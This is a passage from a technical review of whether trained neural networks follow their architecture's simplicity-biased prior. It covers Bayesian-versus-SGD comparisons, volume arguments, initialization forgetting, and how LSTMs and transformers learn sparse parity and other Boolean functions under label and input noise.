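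Small samples explain some of this. The squared-error comparison used only 2,200 trained networks, so a function that training finds once in 10,000 runs had about a 20 percent chance of appearing. The cross-entropy comparison used 10,000 networks, but it can test only relative probabilities, because the researchers had to multiply every Bayesian estimate by about 115,000 to make the estimates add up to 1. The LSTM results are in the same direction as the others, but they are much weaker evidence.

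### What the agreement shows

Mingard and colleagues found that the network misclassifies different images almost independently, which explains part of the agreement on images. If the network gets one image wrong in 10 percent of runs and another in 5 percent, it gets both wrong in about 0.5 percent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of one factor per image. The match across 913 functions is therefore a match on how hard each of 100 images is, and a few difficult images matter most. The same images might also be hard for two quite different learning methods.

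Boolean functions provide a cleaner test because a computer can sample random networks directly, without assuming infinite width. Mingard and colleagues used the seven-bit ReLU network of Valle Pérez and colleagues and specified a target function's outputs on 32 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^96 functions that fit. They drew 10^10 random networks, kept those that fitted these 32 examples, and compared them with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

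For all seven targets, the two sets of probabilities were correlated and similar in size. With cross-entropy, training roughly doubled the probability of the most likely functions. Expectation propagation matched the random networks much less closely than training did, and it greatly underestimated the probabilities for the most complex targets. This suggests that some of the scatter in the convolutional and LSTM comparisons comes from this approximation.

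The targets were all functions that random networks compute fairly often, because otherwise too few samples would have fitted the examples. The test therefore provides little evidence about targets such as parity, and it covers only the fully connected architecture.

#### Changing the prior

Later work by Mingard and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing the prior. They trained the tanh networks whose simplicity bias weakens as the standard deviation of the initial weights grows, using 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs. On simple targets, networks that started with a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than networks that started with 1. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias typically learned functions simpler than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

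A short formula predicted the main trends in the complexity K of the learned functions:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here P(K) is the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K, m is the number of examples, and ε(K) is the error of the functions of complexity K that are closest to the target. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits the examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs has about a 0.1 percent chance of fitting 64 random examples.

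This is good evidence that training doesn't overcome a weak prior. But it doesn't fully separate the prior's effect from training's, because larger starting weights also change the gradients and the path training takes.

### Where the match weakens

Different variants of SGD give different results even though the prior stays the same. The fully connected network's average error on MNIST, with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 examples, was 2.63 percent with Adagrad, 2.20 percent with Adam, 1.23 percent with Adadelta and 1.02 percent with RMSprop. The probabilities from Adam and Adagrad were close to each other, as were those from Adadelta and RMSprop, but the two pairs clearly differed. Reducing Adam's batch size to 32 made its results very similar to those of RMSprop with a batch size of 128.

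Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order, since all four optimizers still favoured functions with high Bayesian probability. That is fair when explaining why networks generalize at all, where the alternatives differ by many orders of magnitude. It is less reassuring when comparing architectures, because changing the optimizer moved the error by up to 1.6 percentage points on MNIST, while adding max-pooling moved it by 0.3 points on Fashion-MNIST.

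Random labels weaken the match much more. With 20 percent of the MNIST training labels randomized, the trained networks still found nearly all the functions with high Bayesian probability. But about three quarters of their runs ended on functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample, and their error was more than twice as high. No simple function fits such labels, so the functions that do fit have more similar probabilities, and the details of training determine which one a network finds.

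Small training sets have a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST examples instead of 10,000, the functions in the Bayesian sample accounted for only about 40 percent of what Adagrad found.

### Arguments from volume

A related argument shows that random networks that fit the data should usually generalize. Imagine drawing random networks until one fits all m examples, a procedure called guess and check. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function exactly. A function with an error above ε fits m independent examples with a probability of at most e^(−εm). The chance of drawing such a function before the target is then at most

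e^(−εm) / p

If p is 1 percent, about 76 examples are enough to keep the error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. If p is 2^-128, as it is when seven-bit functions are chosen uniformly, the formula gives more than 900 examples, although only 128 inputs exist. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so it gives the same number of examples for large and small networks with the same p.

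The argument needs a reason for p to be large. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) supplies one by assuming that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels, so the target is simple and the labels have no noise. A wider random network can match the teacher in many ways because most of its weights are redundant. This result concerns random sampling, not gradient descent. The experiments in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) use guess and check because SGD might favour particular regions among the weights that fit.

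The volume hypothesis holds that gradient descent finds functions that generalize because they occupy most of the region of weight space with low training loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the geometric intuition that if one solution tolerates changes twice as large as another does in each of N weights, it occupies 2^N times the volume. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but generalize badly, and found that these solutions occupied much smaller volumes. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since many small regions can have more total volume than one large region.

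#### Direct comparisons with random sampling

Experiments on the volume hypothesis have produced conflicting results. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein used guess and check with up to 32 training examples and got networks that generalized worse than those trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used simulation methods from physics with much larger training sets. They found that typical solutions were often as good as or better than those from carefully tuned SGD, though in one case the effect disappeared in wide networks.

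Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They tested this on small convolutional networks with max-pooling, using their method for measuring rare regions of weight space and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that training adds a useful bias of its own when there is little data, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data increases.

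Their result agrees with the weaker match that Mingard and colleagues found for small MNIST training sets. But the number of examples can't be the only factor, because the seven-bit networks matched well with only 32. Those 32 examples are a quarter of all possible inputs, which probably narrows down a simple Boolean function far more than 30 photographs narrow down a classifier of clothing.

### How quickly training forgets its starting point

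In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that the prior decides the outcome. They trained ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) on CIFAR-10 after multiplying the spread of the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They define initialization memory as the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across these factors.

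With a nine-layer network, batches of 128 and a low learning rate, SGD fitted over 99.5 percent of the training examples at every scale of starting weights. Yet its test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 percent with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. Standard, well-tuned SGD, which used a higher learning rate and shrank all weights slightly at every step (weight decay), removed the gap completely and reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

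Das and colleagues explain the mechanism with a network that has only two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes a² − b², so the final weights depend on where training began. Three things erode this quantity, each at its own rate:

| Cause | Rate of forgetting | Total over training |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches and finite steps | η²/b per step | sum of η² / b |
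| Weight decay of strength λ | λη per step | λ × sum of η |
| Adaptive step sizes, as in Adam | η per step | sum of η |

In the table, η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. For low-rate SGD with batches of 128, the total in the first row is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which is why longer training barely helped. With weight decay, the memory mostly disappeared once the total in the second row reached about 5. These formulas are exact only for simple linear networks, but they correctly predicted the order in which the ResNets lost this memory.

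Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the prior at initialization. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this. They varied the scale of the initial weights, which should have almost no effect on the prior in these networks because batch normalization rescales each feature to a standard spread and largely cancels the change. If training followed the prior over functions exactly, all the starting scales would give about the same accuracy. The large gap in accuracy between scales under SGD with a low learning rate therefore shows that training departed from the prior. Adam produced no such gap, which is compatible with following the prior.

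The experiment shows that two training procedures can start from nearly the same prior and fit the same data, yet differ in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, which the prior cannot explain. A similar experiment with tanh networks, LSTMs or transformers would be more revealing, because the scale of the weights changes the prior in those networks.

Weight decay may also add a preference for simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the smallest weights that fit the data by itself strongly favours functions with short programs. If so, the prior and training with weight decay both favour simple functions, and we can't tell which is responsible just from seeing that a trained network computes a simple function.

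### Transformers

The comparisons by Mingard and colleagues cover fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, but not transformers. Evidence on transformers is less direct.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how much of weight space behaves like a given trained network. They start at the network's weights, move in random directions until the behaviour changes by a set amount, and calculate the region's volume from the distances moved. For Pythia 31M, a small transformer language model, they estimate that random starting weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region.

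This number covers only one connected region around one set of weights. Other regions may give the same behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of P(f). It also doesn't measure how often training reaches the region. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrinks during language-model training, and that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions than networks that generalize. Both results are consistent with a simplicity bias, but neither compares the Bayesian and trained probabilities of particular functions.

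They also think the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks, because SGD doesn't sample evenly within a region of low loss. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending in a region is proportional to the region's total volume. They add that adaptive optimizers such as Adam may partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions by compensating for how strongly each weight affects the output. That would matter for transformers, which researchers usually train with such optimizers.

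### Simplicity as a justification

Even if training follows a prior that favours compressible functions, this may not explain why the networks predict well. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg criticizes the step from such a prior to good predictions in the tanh study. Mingard and colleagues had noted a similarity between their networks and Solomonoff's idealized method of prediction, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

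Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to eventually make accurate predictions on any sequence that a computer program could generate. Sterkenburg points out that this guarantee comes from giving some weight to every such hypothesis, not from giving more weight to short ones. No method that a computer can run has this guarantee, so a neural network can't gain it by resembling Solomonoff's prior. The match with LZ complexity identifies an assumption built into the network, but it doesn't establish which data the assumption is appropriate for.

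*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a related objection. Classical learning theory proves that learning from a simple class of models generalizes. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual function that the network finds, rather than of the whole class, and they lack a corresponding proof.

Defenders of the simplicity bias can reply that they never claimed it was universally justified. Mingard and colleagues say it helps only if the data are simple, and they cite evidence that real data often are. Images of handwritten digits, for example, have 784 pixels, but by one estimate they vary in only about 15 independent ways. The results for tanh networks support this reply, because the stronger simplicity bias helped on simple targets and lost its advantage on complex ones.

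They can also cite the PAC-Bayes bound from the kernel calculations, which limits the error of a function drawn from the Bayesian posterior whenever P(S), the prior probability of the correct training labels, is high enough. But this theorem doesn't depend on simplicity. A prior that favoured complicated functions would do just as well on data with complicated labels. The architecture has to make the target function likely, and a short description doesn't guarantee that. For example, FIRST is a simple function, but a convolutional network with global pooling on a ring can't learn it from any number of examples.

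## Sparse functions, parity and noise in trained LSTMs and transformers

In Boolean tasks, researchers choose the target function, so they can check whether trained networks succeed on the functions their priors favour. A difference between a trained LSTM and a trained transformer may not be due to their priors, because changing the architecture also changes the path that training takes. Experiments that keep the architecture fixed and vary the optimizer, the amount of data or the loss are more informative, because they leave the prior unchanged.

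### Low sensitivity and sparseness

A k-sparse function has an average sensitivity of at most k bits, but a function with low average sensitivity may be only approximately sparse. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite Friedgut's theorem on this point. For any function with average sensitivity s and any ε, some function of at most 2^(Cs/ε) bits agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of strings, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the strings.

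The number of bits in the theorem grows exponentially with s, and some functions need that many. For example, an OR of 22 ANDs, each with five bits of its own, depends on 110 bits and has an average sensitivity of about 3.5. An OR of 710 ANDs, each with ten bits of its own, depends on 7,100 bits and has an average sensitivity of about 6.9. The second function has about twice the sensitivity of the first but 65 times as many relevant bits, and no function of a small share of those bits approximates it well.

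Majority has fairly low sensitivity but is not sparse. On 41 bits its average sensitivity is 5.1, not much more than the 4 of a parity of four chosen bits. All 41 bits count equally, and a function must depend on about 37 of them to agree with majority on 90 percent of strings.

Knowing that the target is sparse helps a learner much more than knowing that its sensitivity is low. There are at most about 6 billion 4-sparse functions of 40 bits, so roughly 500 random examples are enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, all those with an error above 5 percent. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that if a function's sensitivity is at most k at every string, its values on all strings within 2k flips of any one string determine the whole function. For k = 4 and 40 bits, that is about 100 million strings.

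### Fitting random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random 40-bit strings, gave each a random label, and trained LSTMs and transformers of similar size until they fitted every label. They repeated this with 20 datasets. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

The training data hardly constrain this final sensitivity. The chance that at least two of the 1,000 strings differ in just one bit is about 1 in 55,000. A function that returned 1 only on the roughly 500 training strings labelled 1 would fit the data perfectly, with an average sensitivity below a ten-millionth of a bit. The difference between the architectures therefore comes from the networks and the way they train.

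It's harder to say how much of the gap in sensitivity between the architectures comes from the prior. All the networks started from Xavier weights, with which random transformers are only somewhat less sensitive than random LSTMs. Training may have widened the gap, or the architectures may differ more among the few random networks that fit 1,000 arbitrary labels than among typical random networks. Direct sampling can't settle this, because a random network would almost never fit the labels. Sensitivity also rose partly because it started low, and the experiment included no networks that started with high sensitivity.

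Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings and found that some configurations never learned the labels and their sensitivities stayed near 0. Including such failures in a comparison would make transformers look simpler than they are. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided this by training every network to zero error.

### Parity of all the bits and parity of a few

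LSTMs and transformers differ most clearly on parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both on 30,000 random 40-bit strings, labelled with the parity of either all 40 bits or four chosen bits. They tuned depth, width and learning rate extensively for each architecture. In another test, on 30-bit strings, the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of four of them.

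| Target | LSTM on new strings | Transformer on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | learned | not learned |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | near 50% | learned |
| Mixed task, strings with full parity | near 100% | 50% |
| Mixed task, strings with sparse parity | 50% | near 100% |

The two architectures also failed in different ways. LSTMs fitted all the training examples for sparse parity but did not generalize to new strings, and the functions they learned were much more sensitive than the target. Transformers struggled to fit full parity even on the training examples. In the mixed task, their training accuracy settled at about 75 percent, which is what a network would get by solving half the examples and guessing on the rest.

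Sparse parity is hard because of the search it requires. There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40, and in principle a few dozen labels would usually be enough to identify the right choice. But the parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so a guess with three of the four bits right agrees with the labels no more often than any other wrong guess. To learn the parity of k bits out of n, gradient-based methods are known to need a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Transformers nevertheless learned the task from as few as 2,500 examples in under 10,000 steps. With 1,000 examples, they overfitted in every run.

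Learnable position vectors, which transformers often have, did not help the LSTMs. Neither did dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or a penalty on large weights. Strengthening dropout or the penalty first slowed the overfitting and then stopped the LSTMs from fitting the training data at all. On strings of up to 20 bits, LSTMs and transformers learned both kinds of parity.

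#### The role of the prior

For full parity, the result agrees with the prior, since random LSTMs with large weights computed five-bit parity far more often than random transformers did. For sparse parity, nobody has measured the prior in either architecture. By the automaton argument, LSTMs should rarely compute it. The truth tables that Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled to look for five-bit parity could be used to test this, by counting how often each architecture computes the parity of two or three chosen bits.

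The training procedure also matters. Neither architecture generalized on either kind of parity when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. All the successes came with Adam, and the choice of optimizer doesn't change the prior.

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain why transformers succeed on sparse functions. They expect transformers to learn sparse parity by a mechanism like the one Barak and colleagues described for fully connected networks, in which training slowly amplifies a very small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits. They don't know why LSTMs overfit. Transformers learned all the 3-sparse functions tested on 50-bit strings, even with 10 percent of the labels wrong, but did not generalize well on functions with five relevant bits out of 100.

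### Wrong labels

When Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped 5 to 20 percent of the training labels for sparse parity, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the target without memorizing the errors. LSTMs again fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and stayed near chance on new strings.

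The same pattern appeared with other sparse functions. On ten random 5-sparse functions of 50 bits with 10 percent wrong labels, transformers generalized perfectly, while LSTMs struggled to get above 75 percent accuracy. Other tests used the majority of five chosen bits on strings of up to 200 bits and dictator functions on strings of up to 700, with 10 to 30 percent wrong labels. LSTMs handled the shorter strings but fell below 75 percent on the longer ones.

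Dictator functions are 1-sparse and have very low sensitivity, so the LSTMs' failure on them needs an explanation other than a bias against simple functions. The LSTMs may be forgetting early bits. With Xavier weights and zero biases, the mean-field estimate given earlier implies that the effect of a flipped bit shrinks to about 4 billionths of its original size after 50 steps. Early in training, an LSTM would then get almost no signal from a relevant bit near the start of a long string, and might fit the labels using later bits. Forgetting can't be the full explanation, because LSTMs did learn 40-bit parity, which depends on the first bit as much as the last. Starting them with a large forget-gate bias, which lengthens their memory, would test whether forgetting contributes.

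The transformers succeeded despite wrong labels because they learned the target before they began to memorize errors. In some runs that continued for many more steps, they started to fit the wrong labels as well, so the outcome depends on when training stops, whatever the prior. This training doesn't follow the Bayesian rule from the previous section, which keeps only functions that fit every training label and so gives the true target a probability of zero as soon as one label is wrong.

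### Tasks on which the difference disappeared

Two results from Bhattamishra and colleagues go against their hypothesis. In one experiment, they inserted filler symbols at random places in the strings. The label was still the parity or majority of five chosen bits, whose positions were counted after removing the fillers, so the tasks still had low sensitivity in an informal sense. Both architectures did well on short strings and badly on longer ones. Transformers did better than LSTMs only when string length varied very little.

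The fillers move the relevant bits to different positions in different strings, so to find the seventh bit, for example, a network has to count the symbols that aren't fillers. This suggests that transformers' advantage on the original tasks depends more on looking up fixed positions than on a general preference for low sensitivity.

The other negative result is that transformers did not end training with lower sensitivity than LSTMs on natural language. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures to classify the sentiment of film reviews from two collections, SST and IMDb. They measured sensitivity by replacing one word at a time with a random one, or by adding noise to the word's vector. Sensitivity again rose during training.

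### Trained transformers at 100 bits

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that learned FIRST and majority perfectly at 100 bits but failed on parity. Their theorem can't explain this difference. The successful networks matched the sensitivity profiles of their target functions, which are 1 for FIRST and either 0 or about half the string length for majority. Majority is a demanding test at this length because a single flip can change the output for about 16 percent of random strings.

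Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on majorities and parities of 5, 10, 20 and 50 chosen bits. The results resembled those for full majority and full parity, respectively. Low sensitivity can't explain this pattern, because transformers did better on majority of 100 bits, which has an average sensitivity of about 8, than on parity of five chosen bits, which has an average sensitivity of only 5.

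The difference is easier to explain by what gradient descent can detect. Each bit has a correlation of about 0.08 with the majority of 100 bits. With 10,000 training examples, that is eight times the standard error, so each bit's correlation can be detected on its own. Parity of five bits has no correlation with any smaller set of bits, and there are 75 million ways to choose five bits out of 100. The prior could also favour majority, since a transformer can naturally compute it by averaging over positions. But the results at 100 bits test training at least as much as the prior.

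These networks started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which give nearly hard attention. This initialization is probably not the only obstacle, because Bhattamishra and colleagues also failed to get good results when five of 100 bits were relevant.

### Robustness to noisy inputs after training

A network that computes a function of low sensitivity is less likely to change its output when some input bits are wrong. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the share of strings on which the output changes is at most p times the average sensitivity. The table gives this limit and the actual share for functions of 41 bits when p is 5 percent.

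| Function | Average sensitivity | Limit | Actual share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of five chosen bits | 1.9 | 9% | 9% |
| Parity of four chosen bits | 4 | 20% | 17% |
| Majority | 5.1 | 26% | 14% |
| Parity | 41 | none | 49% |

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the same relationship on real data, measuring sensitivity by randomly changing individual tokens. They found that transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs, fully connected networks and two kinds of convolutional network, across vision and language tasks. Bhattamishra and colleagues found no such gap between transformers and LSTMs on film reviews, so for language the result may depend on the dataset or the exact measure.

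Lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness, and Vasudeva and colleagues made transformers more robust by changing their training, but not their architecture, to lower sensitivity. Similarly, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, was less sensitive and more accurate on film reviews than transformers trained from scratch. A trained network's sensitivity thus depends on what it has learned as well as its prior.

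Encouraging stability can also speed up learning. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) adds a loss term that favours outputs that change little under noise. This cut the training needed for generalization on modular addition and sparse parity by about 35 percent. Networks often show "grokking" on these tasks, where accuracy on new examples rises only long after accuracy on the training examples. The gain came from training alone, because the prior stayed the same.

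### Training on noisy inputs

A preference for low sensitivity helps only when the target function has low sensitivity, as Hahn and Rofin point out. Noise in the training inputs can make this preference a disadvantage. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit with probability p before giving the string to the network. They tested the network on clean strings to see whether it had learned the original function.

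When the inputs are noisy, a different function may predict the labels better than the target does. Flipping labels doesn't have this effect if fewer than half of them are wrong, because the target is still the best prediction for every string. Suppose the target is the AND of two bits and p is 30 percent. When the network sees 11, the chance that the clean string was also 11 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 0 is the better prediction. The best function for the noisy data is therefore the constant 0, which is wrong on 25 percent of examples, while AND is wrong on 25.5 percent.

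For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues derived the expected normalized sensitivity of the best predictor:

(1/π) × arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)]

The best predictor's sensitivity falls from 0.5 without noise to 0.43 when 10 percent of the bits flip, 0.34 at 20 percent and 0.24 at 30 percent. The best predictor isn't always simpler than the target, but Peters and colleagues tested several million random functions of five to eight bits and found none for which it was more sensitive.

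Parity and majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, since each is the best predictor of its own noisy version. On majorities of three or five chosen bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels. On parity of four out of 20 bits, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on clean data, but only transformers succeeded on noisy data.

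On 3,200 random functions that each depend on five to seven of ten input bits, transformers usually failed to learn the target function when the best predictor of the noisy data was simpler than the target. Their accuracy on noisy validation strings was nearly optimal, and they overfitted little. Any method that predicts the noisy data as well as possible will miss the target in these cases, so the failures aren't yet evidence of a harmful simplicity bias.

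#### A trap for simple functions

Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target that predicts the noisy data almost as well as the best function does. They chose one that returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and flipped 20 percent of the bits. Calculating the probabilities shows that the best predictor also returns 1 when there are two ones. It is wrong on 37.6 percent of noisy examples, compared with 38.0 percent for the target, but its average sensitivity is 2.6, while the target's is 3.5.

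The training data provide little evidence for one function over the other. The two functions disagree on about 1,090 of the 10,000 training examples, and on these the best predictor is expected to get about 39 more right than the other, with a standard deviation of 33. Transformers nevertheless converged towards the simpler function. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but they memorized the training data instead.

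The researchers then added a term that lowers the loss when the network is more sensitive. (The abstract describes this as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, but the formula penalizes low sensitivity.) Transformers learned the target when the strength of this term was within a narrow range. The original failure is good evidence of a preference for simple functions, though it can't show whether the preference comes from the prior or from gradient descent. The successful runs show that changing the loss can override this preference without changing the architecture or the prior.

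The term did not help when the simpler function had a larger advantage. Suppose the target is the majority of four chosen bits, with ties counted as 1, and 32 percent of the bits are flipped. The best predictor then returns 1 unless all four bits are zeros, and its error is about 2 percentage points lower than the target's. At each of many strengths of the term, transformers typically failed to learn this target and did no better than LSTMs. This problem was uncommon at flip rates below about 10 percent, where the best predictor for these random sparse functions was usually the target itself.

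### Noisy parity in fully connected networks and transformers

The most recent comparison, *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), uses a fully connected network instead of an LSTM. Paren trained three-layer fully connected networks and three-layer decoder-only transformers to compute the parity of half the bits in a string, with up to 40 percent of the examples mislabeled. The transformers were more robust to noise, while the fully connected networks often overfitted but did better on longer strings, especially with more data.

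The noise result is hard to attribute to the architecture alone. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and, unlike them, were trained with dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorization. Paren accepts that the differences reflect these choices as well as the type of network.

Varying the amount of data gives clearer evidence about training. With 10,000 steps and no noise, both architectures learned parity on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected networks could handle 22 bits, but the transformers got worse. On 18-bit strings, transformers behaved as follows:

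| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformers memorized the examples when there were too few and couldn't fit them in the available steps when there were too many. The prior can't cause the failure on large training sets. If training sampled from the prior among the functions that fit, the probability of finding the target would be P(f)/P(S), which never falls as the training set grows, because P(S) can only shrink. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the data removed much of the problem, and transformers then learned 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. But on 22-bit strings they still fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, despite ten times as many steps.

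Paren also tested whether networks would find a complex rule when simpler but less accurate ones were available. Each input contained five short parities that each predicted the label 60 percent of the time, and one longer parity that always predicted it. A majority vote of the five short parities is right only 68 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected networks and the transformers fitted nearly all the training data but mostly failed to use the perfect parity when it covered ten or more bits. With fresh examples at every step, which made memorization impossible, the fully connected networks improved, while the transformers often did worse than before.
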